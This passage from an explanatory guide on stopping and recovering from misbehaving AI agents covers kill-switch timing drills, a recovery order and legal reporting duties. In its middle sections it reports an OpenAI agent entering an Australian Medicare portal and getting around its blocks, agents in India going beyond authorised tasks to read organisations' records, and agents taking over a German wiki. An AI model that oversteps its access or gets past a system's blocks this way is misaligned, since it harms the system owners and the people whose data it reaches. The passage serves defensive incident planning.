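The company can measure how fast it stops the agent by running a copy with invented suppliers and making it change delivery dates at 20 actions a minute.

Actions before the stop = actions per minute × minutes of delay

In an invented example, an agent that takes 20 actions per minute completes 20 × 15 = 300 actions during a 15-minute delay. Recording each stage of the delay separately shows how long each one takes.

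| Stage | Minutes | Actions during this stage |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk notices the wrong dates | 8 | 160 |
| The clerk finds someone with authority to stop the agent | 4 | 80 |
| They find the instructions and the password | 2 | 40 |
| They disable the account and the last open session ends | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 300 |

The measured time to stop an agent should end at its last action, not when someone presses the switch, because an open session can continue after the account is disabled. If each correction takes five minutes, correcting 300 wrong dates would take 25 hours.

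If any clerk could use the switch and the instructions were on a card beside the screen, the middle two stages would disappear, cutting the delay to nine minutes and the number of actions to 180. Software can stop the agent much sooner. The agent normally takes about two actions a minute, so the company could have the broker block it after 20 actions in any five minutes. In the drill, this rule would have stopped the agent after one minute, when it had taken 20 actions. The rule would also block the agent on some Monday mornings, when a weekend's mail is waiting.

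The rule wouldn't catch an agent that did harm at its normal speed. Such an agent would take 30 actions in 15 minutes, and the delay could be much longer because nothing would look unusual. The company should therefore repeat the drill with a slow failure, and at least once when the person who usually deals with the agent is on holiday.

### The order of recovery

Once somebody has raised the alarm, the company should work in this order:

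1. **Block the agent's actions.** The broker refuses all its requests. This takes seconds and changes nothing on the agent's machine.
2. **Revoke credentials.** An administrator cancels the agent's keys, its open sessions and every other key that its machine could read.
3. **Isolate the machine.** Staff disconnect it from the network but leave it running, because switching it off erases its working memory.
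4. **Preserve the evidence.** They copy the disk, working memory, agent's notes and logs, and ask the model vendor to keep its own records.
5. **Restore a known-good version.** They install the last approved model, instructions, configuration and memory on a clean machine, without live credentials.
6. **Check memory and connected systems.** They look for notes that came from the hostile email, and for changed orders, new mail-forwarding rules, scheduled jobs and other programs that used the agent's output.
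7. **Notify those affected.** The company tells suppliers, authorities and the owners of any outside systems that the agent reached.

Revoking keys comes before isolating the agent's machine because isolation won't stop a thief who may already be using copies of the keys on another computer. Saving evidence has to come before restoration because reinstalling software overwrites it. If two people are available, they can do the first three steps at the same time.

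The restored agent should get its new credentials only after the sixth step. It also needs protection from whatever went wrong the first time. OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July 2026, and within days its agents were using that service to reach the internet again.

Notification comes last in the list because the earlier steps stop the harm, but somebody should start drafting the notice during the first hour. In a first notice, the company can say that it doesn't yet know how many records the agent read.

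Afterwards, the company has to find the cause. The agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method from safety engineering in which the analyst asks why each control allowed the loss. In the late chlorine example, the screen used by the clerk who approved the new date may not have shown when stocks would run out.

### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows how long these steps can take when the agent belongs to somebody else. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal was run by Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare.

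The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. The timeline below comes mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on those documents. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds the date Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) covers the announcement.

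| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and tell the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
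| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

Earlier reports gave the access date as 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

OpenAI said in its email that the model found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The government described the impact as minor.

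Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but it found a way around the blocks. Such refusals could have alerted Services Australia, but the agency learned of the access only from OpenAI. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected it. The portal was old, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. According to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026), the government then ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems.

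The published accounts don't fully agree. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contact with three other government bodies, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". The later timeline says the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from that institute. Both accounts can be true if "normal" meant only that the agent obtained nothing non-public, but an attempt would still have been worth reporting.

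Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking too long and for writing to a public mailbox. The mailbox added about 36 hours because staff checked it once a day. OpenAI itself had already taken 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", as reported in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

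Some checking was reasonable, since the incident turned up in a review of billions of training and test runs. But for those 29 days OpenAI knew of a security hole in a government server that its owner didn't know about, and any criminal could have found it too. An early warning marked "unconfirmed" would have let Services Australia take the portal offline. OpenAI has since apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further incidents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

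The water company should keep its logs for at least six months, and a year is safer. An owner that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had nothing from June to examine when the email arrived.

### India's advisory of 15 October 2026

The Indian cases are similar but less well documented. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, describes a critical advisory from CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team. During online research and evaluation, agents used by AI developers went beyond their authorised tasks and reached real Indian organisations. They read business records, some of them personal or confidential. None of the affected organisations detected the access. They learned of it because the developers found it in internal reviews and reported it.

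CERT-In listed exposed credentials, public code repositories and overly broad cloud permissions among the weaknesses involved. It didn't name the developers or organisations or give a number of records, so outsiders can't check the findings or tell whether they involve any of the developers already mentioned.

The advisory also doesn't show that victims never notice such access. These cases became known through developers' reports, so the count may leave out intrusions that an organisation caught itself, and certainly leaves out those that neither side noticed.

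CERT-In recommends that developers block outbound connections by default, test against invented targets with invented credentials, and notify the owner quickly if an agent reaches a real system. It also recommends an automatic stop when an agent accesses an unapproved outside resource. Such a stop would have helped in the Medicare case only if it could distinguish ordinary browsing of a public website from an attempt to get past the site's restrictions, which is harder than blocking a list of addresses.

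### What each party owes

If the water company's agent gets into a chemical supplier's ordering system, the water company (the operator), the model vendor (the AI supplier) and the chemical supplier (the affected third party) all have work to do. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both operator and AI supplier.

| Party | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Operator | Stop the agent, keep the evidence, and promptly tell the owner of every system the agent reached |
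| AI supplier | Keep its own records of requests and model versions, help investigate, and warn other customers who may have the same problem |
| Affected third party | Provide a contact that someone monitors, check the report, close the hole, and tell people whose data the agent read |

Eurasia Review suggests that the operator's notice should list the system reached, the approximate time, the kinds of data or operations involved, how the agent got in, what stopped it, and what evidence exists. The notice should separate established facts from uncertainties. OpenAI's email described how the agent got in and the kinds of files involved, and offered supporting evidence. Its main faults were when it was sent and the address it was sent to.

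These are reasonable expectations, but the law requires only some of them. Australia had no specific duty for AI developers when the portal incident happened. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the third recommendation is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Some coverage, such as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, described this as an obligation on companies to report immediately. The wording supports the more cautious reading in EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans legislation for 2027.

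It is also unsettled whether the access was a crime. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show whether one took place. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and the government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system's unlawful acts.

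Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US federal law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. It added that the EU AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. Reporting an incident to the AI Office does not by itself inform the victim. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over, but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether the report arrived on time.

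Older rules place the duty to report mostly on the organisation whose data was accessed. EU data protection law requires notification of certain personal data breaches. In India, CERT-In can require organisations to report unauthorised access, according to the law firm JSA (2026). Neither rule helps much if the organisation is unaware of the breach, as the Indian victims were.

Eurasia Review argues that legally requiring developers to publish every anomaly could expose vulnerabilities and discourage researchers from admitting mistakes. It prefers prompt, confidential notice to the owner. Australia's government expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report on time. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, so the remaining dispute is mostly about deadlines, penalties and what counts as an incident.

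A water company's contract with its model vendor can require the vendor to notify a named person within two days of discovering a failure, even before it has confirmed the facts. The contract can also specify how long the vendor keeps its records. The company can publish a security address on its website and have someone read the messages every day, including weekends. Before relying on that address, it should send a test report late on a Friday and see when somebody replies.
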